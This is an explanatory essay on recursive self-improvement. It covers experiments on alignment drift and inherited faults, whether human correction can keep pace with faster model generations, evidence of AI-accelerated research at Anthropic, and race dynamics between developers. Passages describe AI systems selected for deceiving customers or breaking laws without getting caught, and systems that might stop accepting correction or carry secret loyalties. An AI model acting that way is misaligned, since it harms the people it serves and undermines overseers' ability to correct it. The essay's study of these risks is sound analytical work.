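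An experiment in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) shows how well AI can already do the part of the work that has a clear score. The task was to train a strong model using a weaker model as its supervisor. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week, while a group of Claude agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and defined the score, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, where the method would have to work, so a high score didn't reliably predict success there.

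Conitzer's more basic objection is that the first fully automated alignment researcher would be the last system people aligned. If people take no further part once it starts, all later research depends on whether it is aligned with humanity at that moment. Conitzer allows for one possible exception, a system that could simulate people faithfully enough to keep consulting them. An imperfect simulation wouldn't help much, because it would rely on the system's own learned model of people, which could contain the errors that people needed to correct.

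Christiano's argument suggests that the first system could contain errors if it was disposed and able to find them. But people would have to get that disposition and ability right before they stepped back, so Conitzer's objection still applies. The plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe is safer in this respect because people keep reviewing the results, though their review provides less assurance as the research becomes harder to follow. Conitzer also doubts that people could keep up with a very fast process, and thinks that some automated alignment research would be better than none if developers went ahead anyway.

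### Measuring drift over twenty cycles

A few experiments have followed AI systems through repeated changes. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on 189 tasks divided equally among programming, school mathematics and questions that invite common misconceptions. After the model answered, the experimenters' software scored the answer and turned the score into a prompt asking for a better answer. Each task went through up to 20 of these cycles. The change in each cycle came from the prompt, although the paper calls the result an improved model.

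Sahoo and colleagues measured drift by comparing each answer with the initial model's, because small changes from one answer to the next can add up to a large one. Their index runs from 0 to 1 and combines differences in meaning, vocabulary, format and the overall distribution of answers. They set an alarm level of 0.44 using a small set of trial tasks.

| Tasks | Change in quality | Average drift | Broken constraints |
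| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | +18.3% | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | +16.8% | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | +3.8% | 0.354 | 170 |

Drift rose, then levelled off after three to five cycles. More than half of the broken constraints in the truthfulness tasks involved made-up information. The paper gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled before the 20-cycle limit, 27.5% and 91.5%, so the true rate is unclear.

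The levelling-off resembles the equation with c below one and some new error in each cycle, but the index measures change rather than misalignment. It rises even when a model replaces a wrong answer with a right one, and it stays low if a misaligned initial model changes little. The experimenters also stopped work on a task when drift passed the alarm level, which may partly explain the low averages, and they reported no matching run without safeguards. Their study supports measuring drift from a fixed starting point, because comparing each model only with the previous one can miss slow drift, but it's weak evidence that alignment was stable.

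### How a known fault stays in use

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies actual inheritance, though in short programs, not AI models. The programs check whether an action is allowed, such as whether a user may still open a file. The researchers started with correct programs and had language models rewrite them repeatedly, often to make them run more efficiently. Each rewritten program could become the starting point for the next.

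After four generations of fully tested rewriting by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 of 24 programs became unsafe when researchers introduced new rules. All the original programs still worked. One rewrite, for example, saved money by storing a user's permission and checking it again only when the user's own access token changed. It passed every test. Then a new rule let someone higher up withdraw the permission without changing the token, so the program kept allowing actions it should have refused. The rewrites were correct under the old rules, but rewriting had added an assumption that the new rules made false.

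The outcome depended on how the software chose which program to run. In another part of the study, it kept an archive of programs and ranked them by stored test scores. In 22 of 48 runs, it was still using an unsafe program at the end, after 100 rounds of editing, although the archive in each of those runs contained a correct one. The unsafe program had earned its high score under the old rules. When the researchers updated the scores, the software selected programs that passed the main tests in all 48 runs, though new combinations of events still exposed unsafe behaviour in a few of these programs.

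Rejecting bad changes can also preserve a fault. Many systems keep the current version if no proposed replacement passes the tests. That is sensible when the current version works, but it leaves a known fault in operation when the current version has failed too. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 42 faulty programs and asked each for two repairs per program. Both repairs failed in 14 of these 84 attempts. Returning to the original correct program restored safety in all 14 cases, whereas keeping the current program never did. If the new rules had broken every earlier program as well, the safe choice would have been to run none of them until a repair passed.

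The starting point for repairs mattered too. Three other language models tried to repair the same 42 programs over six generations. At the end, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models edited the faulty version, compared with one when they edited the original. If the number of unsafe programs had fallen by a constant factor per generation, c would be about 0.83 for the first method and 0.54 for the second. This conversion is rough, and the difference between the methods was much smaller for some models. Still, both methods used the same models and the same information about each failure, so the share of faults that survives depends partly on how developers organize the work.

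In the core part of the study, which followed programs through 12 generations, the programs ended up fully correct if they had to pass the full set of tests from the start, or if the software returned to an earlier program that passed the current tests. In both cases, they still cost over 43% less to run than the originals, not counting the cost of testing.

### From small changes to new frontier models

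Zhang and colleagues began with programs they knew to be correct, had reliable tests, and used the same language models as editors throughout. Developers of the most capable AI models have none of these advantages. They can restore last year's model, but it has faults too. In recursive self-improvement, the editor changes with every generation, so c and n may also change. A new frontier model also differs from its predecessor in size, training and abilities, so it is more likely than a small edit to jump out of the basin.

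Slow trends are hard to detect in short experiments, even when conditions stay the same. If c = 1.02 and n = 0, an error of 0.1 grows to only 0.13 after 12 generations but reaches 0.72 after 100. Measurements can also be too imprecise. The drift measurements in *SAHOO* typically had a margin of about ±0.04, which is too wide to distinguish an error that disappears from one that settles at 0.02, although the first has a finite total and the second doesn't.

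A closer test would repeatedly retrain a model's weights on data it had produced or selected. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how safety changes under repeated updates. It cites evidence that a model can pass on a trait through data in which the trait isn't visible. It also describes methods in which a model judges its own answers and trains on the judgements, which could reinforce its blind spots. Gong, Bi and colleagues consider it an open question whether protections that work at one stage survive a long series of different updates. They warn that similar faults in successive models don't prove inheritance, since the models may have acquired them separately from a common source.

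There is even less evidence about recovery. Pu and colleagues discuss another survey, by Chen and colleagues, which found few studies that repaired a fault and then let the system keep changing. With so few, it's hard to know whether a correction lasts or has to be repeated in later generations.

The experiments so far are therefore better evidence of how faults can persist than of how often they will. *When AI builds itself* says that rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors, but that the models could also find solutions people have missed. It adds that people may be unable to build the tools needed to tell which is happening. Developers could get some evidence by running every new alignment test on their older models as well as the latest one. Otherwise, if a better test finds more faults in the newest model, they won't know whether that model is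 worse or earlier models had the same faults.

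## Does recursive self-improvement multiply generations or reach a limit?

Whether people can correct the faults in new models quickly enough depends on how many faults each model has and how fast new models arrive. If AI systems build their own successors, generations could arrive at an increasing rate, leaving less time to correct each one. But faster progress might also use up the possible improvements sooner.

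### Endless generations in thirty months

In 1965, I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual task. Those machines could then design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first machine to surpass people in this way would be the last invention they needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

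Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave recursive self-improvement a mathematical form in 1985. If computers do the research that improves computers, each improvement speeds up the next. For example, if the first doubling of their power takes four years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the intervals are 4, 2, 1, ½ years and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into eight years. Solomonoff called the date at which such equations reach infinity the "infinity point", and took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down before then.

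A gentler acceleration has the same effect. If the first generation takes 6 months and each later one takes 80% as long, the whole endless sequence takes

6 + 4.8 + 3.84 + … = 6/(1 − 0.8) = 30 months

Suppose each generation needs 20 corrections and people can make 10 a month, so they need two months per generation. The first five generations last longer than that, but the sixth lasts only 1.97 months.

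| Generation | Begins after | Lasts | Corrections people can make | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 months | 6.00 months | 60 | none |
| 5 | 17.7 months | 2.46 months | 24.6 | none |
| 6 | 20.2 months | 1.97 months | 19.7 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 26.0 months | 0.81 months | 8.1 | 11.9 |
| 20 | 29.6 months | 0.09 months | 0.9 | 19.1 |

People can't use the spare time in the early generations to get ahead, because nobody can correct a failure before observing it. By the end of the twentieth generation, about 205 corrections are outstanding. The shortage starts small, and the developers' own record doesn't show it for the first 20 months, because they have corrected every failure they found.

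Models take time to train, so there can't be infinitely many generations in 30 months. If each generation takes at least one month, the intervals shrink until the ninth generation and then stay at one month, and an endless sequence would take forever. But the sixth generation still gets fewer corrections than it needs. From the tenth onward, people can make only half of the corrections each generation needs, and the backlog grows by 120 corrections a year. A minimum training time prevents this shortage only if it's at least as long as the corrections take, which is two months in this example.

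AI could also help people make corrections. If people's monthly capacity for corrections grew by 25% with each generation, it would exactly offset the shorter intervals, and they would never fall behind. At 10% per generation, the shortage would begin with the tenth generation instead of the sixth. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter argued in 2012 that an observer whose own thinking sped up along with the computers would notice no acceleration, because each generation would last just as long in the observer's own time. AI overseers could speed up in this way, unlike human ones, but people would then have to trust them.

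### When does research pay for itself?

AI research gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas, so faster researchers don't guarantee faster progress. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether progress would speed up or slow down if AI did all the research on AI software and the supply of chips stayed the same. The answer depends on a quantity usually written r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

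In symbols, if S is the efficiency of the software and R is the total research to date, then S = Rʳ. Once AI does the research, better software means more or faster AI researchers, so research proceeds at a speed proportional to S. To double S, the total R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one did, but the researchers work twice as fast. The time each doubling takes, compared with the one before, is

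2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, this is less than one, so the intervals shrink. If r is 1, they stay the same, and if r is below 1, they lengthen. The table is based on an assumed first doubling time of 6 months.

| r | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for endlessly many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 135% | 27 years | infinite |
| 1 | 100% | 5 years | infinite |
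| 1.2 | 89% | 38 months | 55 months |
| 1.5 | 79% | 26 months | 29 months |
| 2 | 71% | 20 months | 20.5 months |

If each generation is one doubling better than the last, the 80% in the earlier example corresponds to an r of about 1.47. When r is below 1, AI that improves AI still makes progress but doesn't produce an explosion. Based on past research on algorithms, Eth and Davidson think r could be high enough for progress to accelerate.

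The value of r cannot stay above 1 forever, because there is presumably some most efficient way to run an AI system, and r has to fall as software approaches that limit. If r starts at 1.5 and drops by 0.1 with every doubling, the first doubling takes 6 months and the fifth takes about 4.4. The intervals then lengthen, to 7 months for the eighth doubling and about three years for the eleventh. With one generation per doubling, there would still be enough time for 20 corrections, despite the temporary acceleration. Time for corrections would run short only if r stayed well above 1 for several generations or developers released several models per doubling.

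Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates how far such an acceleration might go. Its model has three main inputs: how much full automation speeds up research at the start, the value of r, and how far software is from its limits. It gives about a 60% chance that better software alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace from software and chips combined.

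Davidson and Houlden illustrate a large explosion with a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He suggested that a millionfold gain in efficiency might turn 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a human, into 30 million superintelligent ones thinking 120 times as fast as a human. Davidson and Houlden call their model "extremely basic" and don't put much faith in the specific numbers. Their estimate of the ceiling on efficiency is especially weak. In a discussion of the paper, one author explained that it came from asking various people how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain, and accepted that a wider range would be fair, which would make very large explosions more probable.

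A limit on software might also be temporary. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two slower feedback loops that could continue after software levelled off. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other it also builds the factories and machines that produce them. A plateau of several years could therefore end when a new kind of hardware arrived, and people who had relaxed their oversight in the meantime would face another run of new generations.

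### The evidence from Anthropic

Most public evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from one company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, 130 research staff estimated how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have with no AI. Their median estimate was about four times as much, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

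Claude does best when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

Anthropic also tested the models' judgement, using 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's next step to the human's in 64% of cases. But in 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's only about 20% of the time. The models can therefore sometimes improve on a poor decision, but these results don't show that they have better judgement than the researchers.

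Outsiders drew different conclusions from these figures. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated that if a researcher produces eight times as much code, their total output more than doubles. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a true fourfold speedup very unlikely, if that means AI helps employees as much as quadrupling their working hours would. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticized the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and its framing. The company's summary had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

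METR staff later spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing data on unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said that a rate 1.3 or three times as fast wouldn't be surprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

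The main public measurement is a combined score on many benchmarks. By this score, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Scores on many of the benchmarks are also close to the maximum, which makes further progress harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes the same difficulty for public models.

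Readers can't check the central conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted, and Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR accepts no payment for such work. The finding deserves more weight than a company's own survey, but the public version supports the claim that AI R&D at Anthropic has sped up much better than it supports any particular estimate of how much.

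If the doubling is real, AI must be helping researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works this out step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. Since compute has not sped up, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
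2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have sped up by the square of two to three, which is four to nine.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speedup, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated figure. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and the third step of the calculation is a rough guess. The calculation does show why a doubled pace of progress would be hard to sustain. The human workforce is growing no faster than before, so AI's help would have to keep increasing just to maintain that pace.

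Faster progress also doesn't necessarily mean more generations. A company whose models improve twice as fast could release twice as many or make each one a bigger step. Bigger steps leave more time for each model, but each model then differs more from the last one people tested and corrected.

### What could slow the loop down?

The parts of a job that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole job can get, which engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast and people do the other 20% at their old speed, the whole job takes 28% as long, a speedup of about 3.6. Even infinitely fast AI would give a speedup of only five. Human code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, because Claude writes code faster than people can review it. Careful human review eases the correction shortage by keeping new generations from arriving too quickly, but it also gives developers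 a reason to hand the reviewing over to AI.

The need for computing power to run experiments is harder to remove through automation. If labour and experiments matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation, and the supply of chips is fixed, research speed grows only with the square root of S. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if r exceeds 2. With an r of 1.2, which produced an explosion in the table above, each doubling now takes 26% longer than the one before.

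However, *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* points out that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs. If the compute needed per experiment fell in proportion to each gain in software, the same chips could run proportionally more experiments, and the condition would again be r above 1. The true condition could lie anywhere between the two, and small differences determine whether the intervals shrink or grow.

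Training a large model from scratch also takes months. Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could find ways around this, and more efficient training would shorten the runs. Developers could also improve an existing model instead of starting again. A modified model can need new corrections as much as a new one can, so improving existing models would remove the minimum interval that limits the number of generations in the earlier example.

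More chips would allow more experiments, but rapid growth in their supply is hard to sustain. Suppose the total computing power of AI chips sold each year grew 2.5-fold annually. After ten years, yearly sales would provide about 9,500 times as much computing power. Buyers would need far cheaper chips or a far larger economy to pay for that, and enough electricity to run them. Growth in chip supply can support a faster sequence of model generations for some years, but that growth would eventually have to slow unless AI also transformed the rest of industry.

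Physics sets a more distant limit. Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. A modern AI chip performs around 10¹⁵, so about 120 doublings separate the two. In the 30-month example, with one doubling per generation, the 120th generation would finish a fifth of a millisecond before the 30 months were up. Nobody could train a model that quickly, so practical limits would stop the sequence long before it reached the physical one.

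The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that limits of this kind exist but give little reason to expect progress to stop near the human level. He took diminishing returns more seriously. Suppose a system 10% more intelligent than its designer can design one only 5% more intelligent than itself, which can manage only a further 2.5%, and so on. The improvements never end, but no system is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designer. Hutter raised another possibility, that intelligence itself has a maximum, as it does under a mathematical definition he had helped to develop. A perfect player of noughts and crosses, for example, could not improve its results by thinking more. Neither argument shows how close today's systems are to a limit.

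### Forecasts for the next few years

*When AI builds itself* describes three possible futures. In the first, the trend levels off, because giving AI research judgement turns out to require a new idea or because chips and energy run short. In the second, AI does most of the work of building AI, while people still choose the directions and judge the results. In the third, AI systems design and train their own successors, and computing power determines the pace. Anthropic considers the first unlikely and thinks the industry is probably heading into the second. In that future, people could still decide how many generations to build, but they might not be able to examine each one properly.

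ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development by September 2026. "Leading" meant completing most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. OpenAI was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

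Forecasters disagree about what comes next:

- Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.
- Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated Erdil in Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, puts the chance before 2029 above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027.
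- The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*.
- Paul Christiano gives a one in three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports.
- The technologist Ramez Naam argues that no intelligence explosion is imminent, in an article that Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, discusses.

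The shortest forecasts mostly extend the recent acceleration. Cotra notes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders would need that analysis to judge whether the trend can last. Mowshowitz also notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so at least one well-informed forecaster was too cautious.

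About a year of observed acceleration is too short to tell whether an r of 1.2 will last or is about to fall below 1. Even by Erdil's estimate, there is a one in five chance that AI will overtake the best people in only about two years, so any plan that relies on carefully correcting every generation should also work on that timeline.

### What a ceiling would change

Faster improvement can let developers reach a ceiling sooner without reducing the number of generations it takes. Suppose the ceiling is 20 doublings above today's systems, or about a millionfold, and developers build one generation per doubling. At six months per generation, they reach it in ten years. People could make up to 1,200 corrections in that time, and the 20 generations need 400. If each generation instead takes 80% as long as the last, developers still go through 20 generations to reach the same ceiling, but they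 get there in under 30 months, with about 205 corrections for known faults that nobody has had time to make.

The ceiling could then give people time to recover. If developers went back to replacing their models every six months, people could correct 60 faults per generation while only 20 new ones appeared, clearing the backlog in about two and a half years. This would work only if none of the outstanding faults caused irreversible harm in the meantime and the systems still accepted correction.

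Developers might still replace models just as quickly, though, because they would want cheaper and more specialized ones. The efficient software that brought them to the ceiling would also make training cheaper, so they might produce a new model every week. People who can make 10 corrections a month would have time for only two or three per model. If each new model needed even five, they would fall behind again, even though the new models were no more capable.

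A ceiling on abilities would probably still help with alignment. New abilities bring new kinds of faults, so the new error per generation, written n in the previous section, should shrink when abilities stop growing. But it needn't reach zero, because retraining and continual learning can still introduce faults. Any limit on how well a system can pursue its goals also wouldn't determine which goals it pursues.

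## Would competition keep new models coming?

If a company built an AI system that did what people intended, kept its goals as it learned and needed no further corrections, it could stop building successors. But other developers would probably keep building new models, and the faults in those models would still affect everyone.

### Why it is hard to stop alone

A company that stopped improving its model would still have to sell it while rivals released better ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warned that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, which makes the risks of AI worse. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his estimate that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that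 stopped could therefore lose its lead within a year.

Governments have a similar reason to continue, because they fear facing a rival with better AI. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* gives a historical parallel. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while isolated, but its government took them up again after a US fleet arrived in 1853, presumably because it feared conflict with well-armed outsiders.

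Many people in the industry describe this pressure. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race and Proposes Industry Slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believes AI companies want to slow down, but that any company doing so alone risks handing control of the technology to competitors that don't. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country faces strong pressure not to slow down alone. This explanation is plausible, but it also suits companies that don't want to slow down.

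If one company stopped, the worldwide risk would fall only slightly. Suppose five developers each build four generations a year, and each generation has a 0.1% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. The chance of having avoided a catastrophe halves about every 35 years. If one developer stops and the others change nothing, it halves about every 43 years. That gain disappears if the spending of the stopped company's former customers funds one extra generation a year at each of the other four. If the company that stopped was the most careful of the five, the average risk per generation also rises.

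A developer might even keep building new models to protect people. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that well-directed AI systems will probably be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. But a system that never improved would face increasingly capable opponents, so its makers would have a reason to replace it. They could avoid replacing it only if they were dominant enough to stop everyone else from advancing, and no developer has that large a lead.

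### A game between two developers

Conitzer models the decision as a game between two players, who could be companies or countries. Each chooses whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1, and each process that either player starts does expected damage of r to both. One player's payoffs are:

| | The other starts | The other holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
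| Start | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| Hold back | −r | 0 |

In both columns, starting is worth 1 − r more than holding back, so it is the better choice whenever r is below 1, whatever the other player does. But if r is above ½, then 1 − 2r is negative, and both players would be better off if neither had started. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between ½ and 1.

When r = ¾, each player gets 0 if both hold back. One of them could then start and get ¼, which would leave the other with −¾. The other would then start too, leaving both with −½, because that is better than −¾.

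There is no dilemma if r is ¼, because both players start and each gains ½. There is also none if r is 3/2, because a player loses more than it gains by starting, even if the other has already started. Conitzer attended an AI safety event in October 2026 where most people would have put r much higher than 3/2. If developers shared that view, this kind of competition wouldn't make them continue.

But developers may disagree about the risk, and the most optimistic one can act alone. Suppose the true value of r is 3/2, and each of ten developers has an independent 10% chance of estimating it below 1. The chance that at least one starts is about 65%.

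The game also changes if a second process adds no danger, perhaps because recursive self-improvement either always ends in catastrophe or never does. A player who starts then gets 1 − r whatever the other does. With r = 3/2, a player who expects the other to start should start too, because −½ is better than −3/2. A player who expects the other to hold back should also hold back, because 0 is better than −½. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Neither player is tempted to break an agreement to hold back, but each has to trust the other to keep it.

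How much the players need to trust each other depends on the danger. If q is the chance that the other player holds back, holding back is worth −r(1 − q) on average, which is better than starting when q is above 1/r. A player therefore has to be more than two-thirds sure that the other will hold back when r = 3/2, but only more than one-third sure when r = 3. Convincing evidence of danger would make an agreement easier to keep, even if nobody became more trustworthy.

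Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between these two versions. If a second process did half as much damage as the first, the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma for r between ⅔ and 1 and a Stag Hunt for r between 1 and 2. If r is above 2, neither player should start.

Conitzer compares the Stag Hunt to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one neighbour is going to light candles anyway, the other might as well too, since a fire would destroy both homes. Conitzer thinks people would get into this absurd position only by habit, perhaps after years of lighting candles too small to start a fire. AI developers may likewise expect one another to press ahead because everyone always has.

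The model has no extra penalty for falling behind, which governments seem to fear most. Suppose a player who holds back while the other starts loses a further 1, because the other gains a military advantage. In the version where damage adds up, with r = 3/2, holding back when the other starts would then be worth −5/2, and starting would be worth −2. Each player would start if it expected the other to, even though neither would gain by starting alone.

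Developers may also believe that they would build AI more safely than their rivals. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post gave an example in which things have an 80% chance of going well if a company moves fast, but 60% if a rival does instead. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. However, every developer can reason this way, and they can't all be the safest. The example also assumes that only one developer's system matters. If the company and its rival both build one, and both systems have to turn out well, the chance is 48% when the outcomes are independent, so the company would do better to stop and accept the rival's 60%.

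### Selection among AI systems

Competition could also change what AI systems are like without any developer intending it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection can act on AI because it requires only that systems differ from one another, that new systems resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread more than others. Companies already build many different systems and imitate whatever succeeds. Even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse designs, data and training environments from earlier models.

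Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that helps a system spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and a competitor tells its own AI not to get caught breaking it, the competitor's AI has more options and will probably earn more, so other companies copy it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also describes an AI as behaving selfishly if it helps people build successors that are more intelligent but harder to understand, because this weakens human control.

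Over many generations, even a small advantage can change which AI systems are most common. If 1% of AI systems are willing to break the law, and these spread 5% faster per generation than the rest, they make up half of the total after about 94 generations and 99% after about 188. No individual system has to change its goals for this to happen, so the world's AI systems could become worse on average even if every developer prevented drift in its own models.

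*AGI and Lock-in* gives a reason why selection on values could fade. Money, computing power and influence are useful for almost any goal. If developers could give AI any goal cheaply and reliably, a system whose goal was to help people could gather resources as effectively as one whose only goal was to spread, and use them to help people later. The 1% in the example would then stay at 1%.

This works better for a system's goals than for its behavior. Whatever its long-term goals, a system that refuses to deceive customers has fewer options than one that doesn't, and a system that waits for human approval loses time. If a system gives away 1% of its resources every year, after a century it has 37% as much as an otherwise identical system that keeps everything. Regulation could reduce some of these disadvantages, for example by penalizing deception, and Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented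 global coordination could prevent the competition that selection depends on.

Without such coordination, new models would probably keep coming even if selection on values disappeared. Two perfectly aligned systems working for rival owners would still have reasons to build better successors, and someone would have to make sure each successor was aligned too.

### Could AI systems agree to stop?

AI systems might reach an agreement that their owners couldn't. As discussed earlier, they might be able to read each other's code and cooperate on that basis. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests another method, which it calls speculative. Rivals with different values could jointly design an AI system around a compromise and give it the means, including military power, to enforce that compromise even if they later wanted to break it.

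Each party would first have to be sure that nobody had built a secret loyalty into the joint system, which is a difficult alignment problem. A party that expected to win the race might refuse to join or demand better terms. The agreement would also have to bind AI systems that didn't exist when it began.

An agreement to stop developing new models probably wouldn't last long on goodwill alone. If ten parties each had an independent 1% chance per year of breaking it, and a single breach restarted the race, the chance that it was still in force would halve about every seven years. If the other parties could detect and stop 99% of breaches, that chance would halve only about every 690 years. Even then, a constant yearly risk would eventually end the agreement.

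### What Anthropic did in November 2026

A recent decision by Anthropic suggests how far a leading developer will slow down on its own. On 30 November 2026, its CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the delay, and Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if needed. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

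No law required Anthropic's six-week delay. But the company's other research continued, so the delay postpones progress by much less than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

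A wait that applies to every new model causes more delay, because it slows each round of AI-assisted research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence. Their results are similar to Lifland's but don't independently confirm them, because both rely on the same forecasting model.

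| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every model | AI research fully automated | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every model | Nearly all white-collar work automated | about 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
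| 60- to 90-day wait for every model | AI research fully automated | about 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every model | Nearly all white-collar work automated | 3.5 to 5 months |

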